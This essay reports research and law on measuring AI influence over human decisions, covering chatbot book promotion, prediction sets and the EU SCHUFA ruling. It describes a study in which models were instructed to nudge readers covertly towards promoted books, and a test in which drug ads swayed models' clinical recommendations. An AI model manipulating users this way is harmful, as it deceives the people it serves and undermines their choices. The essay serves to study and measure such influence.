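Salvi and colleagues tested whether the system had pushed readers into choices they immediately regretted. After a survey asking whether readers had noticed any bias, the researchers offered them $1 to give up their book. They then explained the experiment, revealed which books the system had promoted and repeated the offer.

| Arm | Kept the book | Change after the explanation | Reported noticing bias | Detection accuracy |
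|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 33.1% | −1.2 points | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | −3.2 points | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Active persuasion | 37.6% | −5.2 points | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 38.7% | −5.0 points | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | −5.2 points | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Readers in the persuasion arms kept their books at least as often as the other readers, and the differences between arms were not statistically significant. They were also about as confident that the book suited them. The researchers conclude that the models had convinced these readers, because people who had merely given in would have taken the cash.

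Offering readers a dollar in place of the book is a crude test of whether they liked the promoted books as much as the ones they would otherwise have picked. Suppose a reader values her own pick at $5 and the promoted book at $2. She would keep either one over the dollar, so the keep rate would be the same even though the promoted book is worth $3 less to her. Equal keep rates therefore show only that the promoted books were usually worth at least about a dollar to readers.

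The explanation had a larger effect than it appears to have in the table, because most readers had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. In the active persuasion arm, 26 of the roughly 152 readers who had kept their book, or one in six, exchanged it for the dollar after the explanation, and five other readers switched from the dollar to the book. In the search arm, ten of about 133 gave up their book. If all 26 had promoted books, and readers had kept promoted and unpromoted books equally often, more than a quarter of those with a promoted book gave it up.

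### Who noticed

Readers who reported bias also picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of those picks that were promoted, counted as zero for anyone who noticed no bias. The low accuracy figures come mainly from these zeros. Among the 22.3% of readers who reported bias under active persuasion, 80.1% of picks were correct. Among those who reported bias in the search arm, 24.4% were correct, barely better than guessing.

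Under active persuasion, promotion swayed at least 41.2% of readers, but only 22.3% reported any bias, so at least 18.9% were swayed without reporting it. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an earlier experiment with 179 people, also found that participants struggled to detect advertisements inserted into a chatbot's answers.

Responses in the labelled arm suggest that the survey undercounted readers who recognized the promotion, though. About 60% of readers in that arm said they had noticed no bias, even though they had been warned beforehand and every promoted book was labelled. Some may have ignored the labels, while others may have understood that the shop was promoting certain books but not considered that bias. If readers in the other arms took a similar view, more of them recognized the promotion than reported noticing bias.

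### Whether standing by a choice makes it one's own

The similar keep rates suggest that some readers would keep whichever book they picked. Such a reader might pick and keep a spy novel when using the search page, but pick and keep a submarine thriller when using the persuasive chatbot. Keeping the thriller doesn't show that she would have chosen it without the AI, so endorsement and the changed-choice share can both be high.

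Both choices may still be hers. People often buy a book because a friend praised it, and nobody thinks the friend made the decision for them. On this view, a choice is the reader's own if she understood her options and acted on reasons she accepts, whoever supplied them.

In the experiment, chance picked the book, and the model then generated reasons why this reader would like it. A friend usually starts with what the reader likes and then thinks of a book. If the software had marked a different title, the model would have generated reasons for that one instead. The reader might sincerely say that she chose the thriller for its naval history, but this explains little about why she has the thriller rather than one of the other four books.

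She still had some control, because all five books closely matched her request and she could ask for more or reject the promoted one. In the terms Aghion and Tirole use for companies, she had real authority over the kind of book, while the system had much of the real authority over which title she chose.

A choice is more plausibly the reader's own if she still wants it after learning how it came about, and most of those who had kept their books still wanted them after the explanation. But they learned only which books the system had promoted. They didn't get a fair account of the books the model had disparaged, and they were offered a dollar as the alternative rather than another book. Letting readers choose again from neutral descriptions of the same five titles would be more informative, although they would still remember the sales pitch.

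### When a new option changes how the others look

The promoted books in this experiment would have appeared on the list anyway, because the software marked them only after finding them. Adding an option that wouldn't have been there creates a further problem, because it can change how people judge the other options.

In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) recall a well-known case in which the American retailer Williams-Sonoma introduced a larger, more expensive bread maker and sales of its existing model rose, although that model's price and quality had not changed. Psychologists have found several such effects. In the decoy effect, an option becomes more attractive when a plainly worse alternative to it is added. In the compromise effect, people favour an option more when it falls between two extremes.

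These effects mean that an inserted option can influence people who never take it. Suppose 60 of 100 shoppers buy a basic bread maker and 40 buy a better one. The shop adds a luxury model, and purchases become 45 basic, 50 better and 5 luxury. The basic model lost 15 buyers, so at least 15% of choices changed, even though only 5% of shoppers bought the luxury model. Researchers therefore need to compare the whole pattern of choices with and without an inserted option to measure its influence.

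Guo and colleagues show in a theoretical model that this kind of influence can harm people even when an AI honestly tries to rank products by what is best for them. Three products differ in quality, and an online platform sells two of them. An AI assistant can find all three. Based on how much the buyer values quality, it lists the two products that offer her the most value after subtracting their prices. She then compares the two herself.

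Her comparison is distorted in a particular way. Whichever attribute differs more in proportion between the two products, price or quality, stands out and gets its full weight. She multiplies the other by δ, a number between ½ and 1. For a buyer who values each unit of quality at θ, a product of quality q and price p is really worth θq − p. When price stands out, it feels to her as if it were worth

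δθq − p.

The invented figures below show how this can go wrong for a buyer with a δ of ½. Without the AI assistant, she sees only products A and C. The assistant adds product B, and the sellers lower their prices in response.

| | Value to the buyer | Price | Real gain | Perceived gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, without AI | $200 | $80 | $120 | $20 |
| C, without AI | $100 | $35 | $65 | $15 |
| A, on the AI's list | $200 | $76 | $124 | $24 |
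| B, on the AI's list | $160 | $50 | $110 | $30 |

She buys A without AI but B with it. B costs $30 less than her original purchase but is worth $40 less to her, so she ends up $10 worse off, even though A is still available, costs less than before and comes first in the assistant's ranking.

The buyer switches because B makes A look expensive. She counts each dollar's worth of quality as 50 cents, so she will pay up to 50 cents for it. Choosing A over C costs her 45 cents for each extra dollar's worth of quality, but choosing A over B costs 65 cents. Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox, because the assistant ranks each product correctly for the buyer but doesn't account for how the two will look side by side.

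Testing whether the best option is on the list, or whether the ranking is accurate, would not detect the problem. At the same prices, this buyer would be $14 better off if an AI agent proposed A for her approval instead of showing her the list, because she loses that money by controlling the comparison herself. But sellers would set different prices if they knew that an agent was choosing, and in the model this leaves some buyers worse off than they would have been without AI.

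The harm also falls on only some buyers. When the platform sells the best and worst products, as in this example, the assistant lowers both prices and leaves buyers better off as a group. The researchers assume the distortion rather than measure it, so their model shows that an accurate shortlist can lead to a worse purchase, but not how often it does.

### Low stakes and an instructed motive

The book experiment probably overstates how easily a chatbot could steer more serious purchases. Almost two-thirds of readers preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so most of them can't have cared much which one they picked. (The researchers later had to pay readers the price of the books instead of sending them, but nobody knew this during the study.) The five titles on each list were also similar enough to answer the same request, so people lost little by following the AI, as with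 the equally qualified job applicants in the résumé experiment. Someone choosing a laptop or a pension has more reason to check whether the AI's suggestion is the best option.

The study also covers only one product type and one shopping session. With repeated use, people might come to trust a chatbot more or less. The estimate could also be too low because the promoted books were chosen at random, whereas a real advertiser would promote books to the readers most likely to want them.

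Random promotion also means the promoted books cost no more than the others on average, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot would steer people towards expensive products. ProMarket, an economics website, describes a separate experiment in which people who relied on conversational AI for shopping advice tended to spend more without getting better products.

The 61.2% is hard to apply elsewhere, mainly because the models were instructed to "strongly nudge the user" towards promoted books. In the active and concealed arms, the instructions also stated that participants had consented to deception. A company couldn't truthfully tell its chatbot that about ordinary customers, and a model might be less likely to mislead people without that assurance.

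The companies behind many assistants may have no comparable motive. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and appear separately, with a label. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that Anthropic promises no ads in conversations with Claude, while Google may place them above, below or, in some markets, within its AI Overviews. If advertisers do not influence an assistant's answers, the persuasion arms show what a model could do under different instructions rather than what that assistant does now.

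Keeping advertisements out of a chatbot's answers may require keeping them away from the model. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled advertisement for a drug raised the share of responses that chose that drug from 35% to 47.6%. The test measured what the models recommended, not what doctors prescribed.

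Adding a short request to the prompt may give users some defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that this removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models tested, except when the sponsored products were harmful. It, too, measured only the models' output. Shoppers would also have to think of making the request, and most readers in the book experiment reported nothing that might have prompted them to do so.

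The operator of an ordinary assistant could measure the assistant's influence without telling it to sell anything. When several products suit a request about equally well, the operator could randomly choose which one the assistant describes first and at greatest length, then compare how often people buy each product with and without that advantage.

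## Prediction sets: when people may choose only from the AI's list

Readers in the book experiment could turn down all five of the chatbot's suggestions and ask for more. In some decision-support systems, people must choose from the AI's list. A classifier, a model that sorts things into categories, narrows the possible answers to a list called a prediction set, and the person picks one. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed such a system and tested it in simulations. A compulsory list spares people from having to judge when to trust a single recommendation, which they find hard.

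The tasks in this research have right answers, so researchers can count the mistakes that a list causes or prevents as well as the choices it changes.

### How the system draws up a list

The lists come from a statistical method called conformal prediction, which includes the right answer at a rate the designer chooses. The designer first sets aside some examples with known answers, and gives each a score equal to one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the right answer. A high score therefore means a bad miss. The designer then sorts the m scores from lowest to highest. To leave the right answer off no more than a fraction α of lists, the designer sets the threshold q at the score in position

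(m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For a new picture x, the list contains every label y for which

1 − f_y(x) ≤ q,

where f_y(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to that label.

Suppose nine held-out pictures have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95, and the designer accepts an α of 20%. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.85, and the list includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. If the classifier gives a blurry animal a 50% chance of being a dog, 27% a cat and 16% a bear, all three go on the list. If it gives another picture a 97% chance of being a car, the list contains only "car".

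This works because the new picture's score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions among the other nine scores, provided all the pictures come from the same source. In eight of those positions, it is no higher than the eighth score, so the right answer is on the list. With an α of 40%, the threshold would drop to the sixth score, 0.55, and only the dog would remain. Lowering the threshold can remove labels but never add them, so every label on a picture's shorter list is also on its longer ones.

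The 80% is an average over pictures. A system could include the right answer for 98% of easy pictures and 62% of hard ones and still meet the target. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that it is unclear how such guarantees relate to what decision makers want. A doctor with a difficult patient, for example, needs to know how often the list includes the right answer for similar patients.

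### Strict and lenient lists

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared a strict system, which accepts only answers from the list, with a lenient one, which encourages people to use the list but lets them answer something else. Under the strict system,

accuracy = (chance that the right answer is on the list) × (chance that the person picks it when it is there).

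Shortening the list makes it more likely to omit the right answer, but also makes the right answer easier to pick when it is there. The top and bottom rows below use accuracy figures from the study, and the middle row is invented:

| List | Right answer on the list | Person picks it when it is there | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 labels | 100% | 76% | 76% |
| A short list | 96% | 93% | 89% |
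| Only the classifier's top label | 85% | 100% | 85% |

Accuracy can therefore rise as the person's freedom to choose falls, but only up to a point, because a person given a list with a single label contributes nothing to the choice.

The study asked 2,751 people online to identify objects in 1,200 pictures distorted with visual noise. Each picture showed one of 16 things, such as a dog, a knife or a truck. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. The researchers used 120 of the pictures to set thresholds. They then collected 194,407 answers, covering every list that any threshold could produce for each picture, so they could compare thresholds without assuming a model of how people choose. In the lenient version, the list ended with an "Other" option that let people pick any remaining label.

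People were more accurate with strict lists than with lenient ones at every threshold that performed well. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation based on people's unaided answers to the same kind of pictures. In the simulation, the best accuracy with strict conformal lists was 91.9%, compared with 77.1% for people alone and 85.7% for the classifier.

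To explain why leniency hurt, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez counted how often people in the lenient version found a right answer that was missing from the list, and how often they missed one that was on it. The misses were more common. This fits the result but doesn't fully explain it, because people would have missed some of those answers with a strict list too.

The advantage of strict lists also depends on whether the people choosing have information the AI lacks. These participants saw only the picture, which the classifier had also processed. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County could draw on their own records, and a strict list would have stopped them from acting on that information.

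### Predicting answers to lists that nobody saw

The 120 threshold pictures allow 120 different settings, and testing each one separately would take many participants. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez reduce the work with an assumption they call counterfactual monotonicity. They assume that a person who would pick the right answer from one list would also pick it from a shorter list for the same picture, made by removing only wrong answers.

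If someone correctly picks "dog" from a list of dog, cat, bear and bird, we can infer that she would also have picked it from a list of just dog and cat. If she had wrongly picked "cat" from the shorter list, we could infer that she would also have been wrong with the longer one. And if a strict system's list omits the dog, her answer must be wrong. From each answer, researchers can therefore infer whether she would have been right with many lists she never saw. By always testing the middle setting among those still unresolved, they can settle at least half of them with each answer, so about seven answers provide as much information as 120.

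The assumption can be used to predict whether a person would answer correctly, but not which wrong label they would choose. It can also fail. In the earlier bread-maker example, adding a luxury model led some shoppers to switch from the basic model to the better one. If the better model had been the right answer, removing the luxury model would have made those shoppers answer incorrectly.

Nobody can test the assumption directly, because each person can see a picture for the first time only once. The researchers tested a weaker version, interventional monotonicity, which says that people are on average at least as likely to be right with the shorter list. They divided the pictures into five levels of difficulty and looked only at lists that contained the right answer. Accuracy was higher with shorter lists, except on easy pictures, where people were nearly always right.

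One weakness of this comparison is that the shorter lists came disproportionately from pictures that were easy for the classifier to label, because a two-label list contains the right answer only if the classifier ranked that answer first or second. Grouping the pictures by how hard people found them reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The researchers also take the success of their search for the best threshold as a sign that the stronger assumption roughly holds. This is weak evidence, because the search still worked well when they deliberately broke the assumption by shuffling right and wrong answers among the lists for each picture. Even when they did this for every picture, the threshold they found gave accuracy only 3.8% below the best available.

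### Right answers lost to the list

A list that raises average accuracy can still make some people wrong who would have been right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. An invented example shows how to estimate it for the short list in the earlier table. Suppose people first label 100 pictures without any list, and the researcher then checks which of their answers the list would have allowed:

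| Answer without a list | On the list | Off the list |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 | 3 |
| Wrong | 10 | 14 |

Under a strict system, the three people whose right answers are off the list can no longer choose them. If counterfactual monotonicity holds, these are the only losses, because the other 73 people would still pick the right answer. The harm is then exactly 3%, which the researcher can calculate before anyone uses the system.

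Under the weaker assumption, the list might lead some of the 73 to a wrong answer, as long as it helps at least as many others. It can help only people who were wrong alone and whose list contains the right answer. The list contains the right answer for 96 pictures, and people were already right on 73 of those, so it could help on at most 23. The harm could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 26%. Straitouri and colleagues also found that the range was often wide in real data.

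To keep harm below a chosen limit, they lengthen the lists until few enough right answers fall off them. If k of n test cases have a right unaided answer that the list would exclude, the rule is

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ limit.

With 199 cases and a limit of 5%, at most nine can be of this kind. The 1 added to the numerator and denominator accounts for the next, unseen case. If counterfactual monotonicity holds and new cases resemble the old ones, the expected harm stays within the limit.

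The researchers tried limits of 1% and 5% on data from the picture studies. Every system that shortened the lists caused some harm, and the 1% limit ruled out the most accurate settings. A designer may therefore have to give up some correct answers overall to protect those that people would have got right alone. The rule controls only the average, so the remaining harm could fall mostly on one group of people. It also counts all mistakes as equally bad, although confusing two illnesses can matter far more than confusing a cat with a dog.

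### Influence when nobody can override

Under a strict system, people can't choose a label outside the list, so the override rate is always zero. It would be zero even for a list of all 16 labels, which rules nothing out, or a list of one, which leaves the person nothing to decide.

The unaided answers are more informative. Anyone whose own answer is off the list has to choose something else, so

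changed-choice share ≥ share of unaided answers that are off the list.

In the invented example, this minimum is 3 + 14 = 17%. It needs no assumption about how people choose and can be calculated before anyone sees a list. It would not hold for a lenient list, where people can keep an answer that the list leaves out.

Knowing how accurate people are with the list raises the minimum slightly. If they get 89 of 100 pictures right with it, at most 73 of those were right before, so at least 16 wrong answers became right. Adding the three that became wrong means the list changed at least 19% of answers. If counterfactual monotonicity also holds, the 73 right answers that are on the list don't change, so the share is at most 27%. Most of these changes are improvements, so the list changes many more answers than it makes wrong.

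People choosing from the list still affect the final choice. The classifier's top label is right for about 85 of the 100 pictures, and people using the list are right for 89, so they must choose a different label at least four times. An override rate based on the top label would be above zero, but it would not measure the influence of the labels left off the list.

The combination of labels in a list can matter as much as the number of labels. De Toni and colleagues give an example with three possible labels, whose probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%. The person often mistakes the two less likely labels for the most likely one, but never confuses them with each other. A conformal list adds labels in order of probability, so the highest accuracy it allows here is 49%, when it shows all three. Leaving out the most likely label raises accuracy to 60%, because the person can always tell the remaining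 two apart.

In this example, the designer improves the result by removing the answer most likely to be right. This requires a good model of the person's mistakes, which a designer with other aims could use to steer choices towards a preferred option. The person would still make every final choice, and the log would again contain no overrides.

### Narrowing choices during a wildfire

Many jobs involve a series of decisions in which each affects the next. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested strict lists on such decisions in a computer game about fighting a wildfire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, and then the fire may spread to neighbouring ones. The system fades out some of the burning tiles, which the player can't choose.

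An AI agent the researchers trained on the game scores each burning tile, and the system rescales the scores so the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The player may choose any tile whose score is within ε of the best. If the scores are 1, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.60, an ε of 0.1 leaves the first three tiles, an ε of 1 leaves them all, and an ε of 0 leaves essentially only the AI's favourite. The system also adds a small random bonus to every score except the best. This makes results change smoothly with ε, so the researchers can find a good value with fewer games.

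The study's 1,600 participants each played ten games, with games and values of ε assigned at random. Players lost a point for each tile that caught fire. The AI alone did much better than people alone. With the best value of ε, around 0.1, players limited to the AI's list did 29.65% better on average than people with a free choice, and 2.31% better than the AI alone.

Removing the AI would therefore lower the score far more than removing the person would. The 2.31% is probably a little too high, because the researchers tried dozens of values of ε and picked the best one using the same games. But a small gain in the score doesn't mean players made few decisions of their own, since two players might put out quite different fires and save the same number of trees.

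Counting changed choices is harder in a game like this. If the list leads a player to choose a different tile at the first step, she faces a different fire at the second, so researchers can't meaningfully compare her later moves with those she would have made alone. They can still compare first moves or the results of whole games.

### Lists that people can argue with

A conversation with an AI usually works more like a lenient list, where people may also choose answers that aren't on it. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues studied conversations in which the person and the AI both revise their answers. This extends *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), where the person proposes a set of answers and the AI revises it once.

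In one experiment, 50 people counted shapes in a cluttered image, 20 times each. A participant saw the image for one second and guessed a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI working from a noisier copy then showed a list of likely counts, and the participant saw the image again for half a second and revised the guess. After one more list from the AI, the participant gave a final range. As with drug alerts, the record shows whether people changed their answers after seeing the AI's advice.

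The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the AI. After every round, each version adjusted its lists to meet targets for how often it could drop a right answer the person had proposed and how often it could fail to supply one the person had missed. In the version with strict limits on dropping right answers, people who began with the right count abandoned it 5.1% of the time if the AI kept it on its lists and 35.3% if the AI dropped it. In a version with looser limits, people who began with a wrong range found the right count 35.8% of the time if the AI supplied it and 6.4% if it didn't.

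These gaps probably overstate the lists' effect. The AI is more likely to omit the right count when an image is confusing, and people are more likely to waver on those images whatever the AI shows them. Comparing the randomly assigned versions avoids this problem. People abandoned right answers more often when the AI was allowed to drop more of them, and corrected wrong answers more often when the AI was required to include the right count more reliably. With only 50 people across three versions, the size of these effects is uncertain.

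Almost two-thirds of the people whose right answer the AI left off its list still kept that answer, which none of them could have done if they had been allowed to choose only from the list.

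## Credit scores and European law: when a recommendation counts as the decision

A bank that receives a poor credit score for an applicant can still lend to them, just as people in some of the counting experiments could keep an answer that the AI had left off its list. If the bank almost never lends in such cases, the applicant could argue that the score decided the outcome. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, accepted a version of this argument.

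### The SCHUFA case

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the predictions to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a woman, whom the court calls OQ, a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and declined to reveal which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner sided with SCHUFA, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself count as a decision.

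Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

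The CJEU treated the credit score itself as the decision, rather than the bank's refusal of the loan. If the refusal had been the decision, Article 22 might not have applied, because a bank employee may have taken part in it. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. For the remaining condition, a significant effect on the applicant, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that producing a score is an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

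The judges were worried about a gap in the law that would let companies easily avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scores under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not explain them because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates them.

### A question of evidence

After this judgment, an applicant can try to show that the score determined the outcome in practice, even though the bank had the formal authority to lend. The proof depends on how lenders behave. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding. The same scoring formula could therefore produce automated decisions at one bank and only advice at another, although SCHUFA does the same work for both.

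The CJEU set no percentage for "strongly". Its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), uses the phrase "a determining role", which is no more precise. The court also didn't say what to compare the bank's decisions with.

That omission matters because a bank with a high refusal rate among people with low scores might have refused them anyway. The same objection applies to a low override rate. Suppose two banks each refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Each bank then hides the score from randomly chosen loan officers, who see only the applicant's income and account history. These officers refuse 90 of every 100 such applicants at the first bank and 30 at the second. By the bounds in the first section, the score changed between 7% and 13% of these decisions at the first bank, and between 67% and 73% at the second.

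The judgment can be read as covering both banks or only the second. The word "determining" suggests the score must have made a difference. But the court's concern about explanations applies equally to an applicant at the first bank, who has been refused with a low score on file and can't find out what produced it. A bank's written policy would probably carry more weight in court than an experiment. If the policy tells staff to refuse anyone below a certain score, it would be hard to argue the score was only advice.

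A fixed cutoff also makes the influence easier to measure, using the comparison Angelova and colleagues made for the bail algorithm. If approvals fall from 80% to 5% across a single point at the cutoff, and nothing else changes there, the score determined the outcome for about three-quarters of applicants near the cutoff.

Article 22 protects individuals, which could matter for shortlists. Like the people whom micro1's AI interview eliminated, job applicants whom an AI leaves off a shortlist never reach the manager who makes the final choice. The SCHUFA judgment didn't concern hiring, but its reasoning seems to apply more easily to these excluded applicants than to those the manager considered.

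### What the court left open

Because the CJEU doesn't settle the disputes that national courts refer to it, it left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a section of Germany's data protection law on scoring provided a valid exception to the prohibition. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, partly because that section regulates the use of scores and not their production. If it found a valid exception, it would still have to check that SCHUFA met the GDPR's general conditions for processing personal data.

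Courts elsewhere in the EU must follow the CJEU's interpretation, but they must decide for themselves how heavily a lender, employer or landlord relies on a score. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the ruling means that human involvement at the bank makes no difference if staff almost always follow the scores. That is a fair reading for cases with similar facts, but it leaves open what would happen if staff examined every file and still agreed with the score 97% of the time.

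In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that people subject to such a decision are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach their result. The case involved the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria and a customer whom a phone company had refused a contract. The explanation helps an applicant challenge a score, but it doesn't show how often the phone company departs from the agency's scores.

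### Proposals to change Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. One change would have altered the structure of Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of that change from a compromise text drafted in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate.

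According to the Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a second draft in April kept Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions but clarified when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. A bank could rely on the contract exception even if its staff could make the decision themselves. This could make automated decisions easier to justify, but it wouldn't change whether a score counts as the decision.

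The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on the final text can't start until the European Parliament has a position too. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, by the count in GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The version of Article 22 that the court interpreted was therefore still the law in early December 2026.

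### Tests in Britain, California and New York

Britain replaced its own version of Article 22 with new rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Organizations may make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people and let them contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

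Under the British regulator's guidance on AI, which predates the act and isn't binding, reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it together with other information. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. So a high agreement rate raises suspicion, which the organization can answer with evidence of real review.

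California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using the technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, have until January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

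These conditions all concern the reviewer. A bank that met them would fall outside the rules even if its staff refused every applicant with a low score. Under the SCHUFA judgment, that pattern could make the score itself a decision. An earlier Californian draft was closer to the European approach because it also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the regulator dropped that part before adopting the rules.

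New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules define this phrase narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including human judgment.

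The weight on paper can be a poor guide to influence. In an invented example, an employer gives the interview 60% of the total and the AI's score 40%:

| | AI score (40%) | Interview score (60%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 90 | 70 | 78 |
| Second candidate | 50 | 80 | 68 |

The interviewer preferred the second candidate, but the first gets the job. The AI's scores differ by 40 points and the interviewer's by only 10, so the AI has more effect on the total despite its lower weight. The employer doesn't meet the city's test on weights. A lawyer might argue that the AI overruled the interviewer, but the employer could answer that it only followed its formula.

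An employer whose tool falls under the law must commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. For example, if it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.75. The audit can reveal an unfair tool, but it doesn't measure how closely managers follow the tool. The employer judges that earlier, when deciding whether the law applies.

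### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, from which the system calculated a profile. The government presented the system as an aid to clerks, who could change the profile. They reportedly did so in about 0.6% of cases.

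If that figure is right, the computer's profile became the official one about 994 times in 1,000. As with the bail judges, agreement alone doesn't show how many outcomes the computer changed, and nobody ran a trial that hid the system's result from some clerks. A clerk who thought someone belonged in another profile could also enter the answers differently before the system calculated anything, and the figure would miss this because the record would show no override.

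The figure does limit how many mistakes the clerks can have corrected after the calculation. The share of wrong profiles corrected can't exceed

override rate / share of profiles that were wrong.

If 5% of profiles were wrong, clerks caught at most 12% of the errors (0.6/5), even if every change they made was an improvement. If 10% were wrong, they caught at most 6%. If only 0.6% were wrong, they could have caught every error. An independent review of a random sample of cases would show which of these error rates is closest to the truth, and would probably be more useful to a court than a more precise override rate.

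Polish researchers reported that clerks rarely intervened because they had little time, feared repercussions from supervisors and believed that the computer was objective. These reported reasons are better evidence of weak human control than the 0.6% alone, because they explain why clerks might leave a profile unchanged even when they doubted it.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, set out which personal data the system could use. The ruling was not based on the clerks' role. The government abandoned the system in 2019.

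### Approving a decision and overseeing it

A clerk's approval can be legally required and still have no effect on what the computer recommends. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that being a necessary step in a decision is different from overseeing it. They compare a necessary step to a gate, because nothing happens until the person acts, and oversight to a switch, because the process runs by itself unless the person intervenes. A mandatory signature is therefore a gate, even when signing has become routine.

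Suppose a loan officer must sign every recommendation before it takes effect, and she signs all 1,000 that she receives. Her signature is necessary for every one, because none would take effect if she stayed at home. But every applicant would get the same result if the bank replaced her with a rubber stamp, so her judgment made no difference to these 1,000 cases.

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and able to intervene to substantially reduce the risks it creates. Signing doesn't make the loan officer an overseer, but a colleague who watches for unusual patterns of refusals and can suspend the system might be one, even if she signs nothing. One person can hold both roles, though this is awkward because she would be checking a process she helps to run. Baum and Laux suggest adding a second, independent reviewer who looks at overall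 patterns, or showing the first reviewer where her judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

They use this distinction to compare two European laws. The wording of Article 22 suggests that a human presence in the decision might be enough. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and these include most systems used for credit scoring and hiring. Baum and Laux conclude that good oversight from outside the process may protect people better than a compulsory approval. The SCHUFA judgment narrows the contrast somewhat, because the court considered the score's effect and not just the bank's formal role.

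Article 14 will apply later than lawmakers first planned. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes a compromise that delays duties for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028. Parliament approved the changes in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

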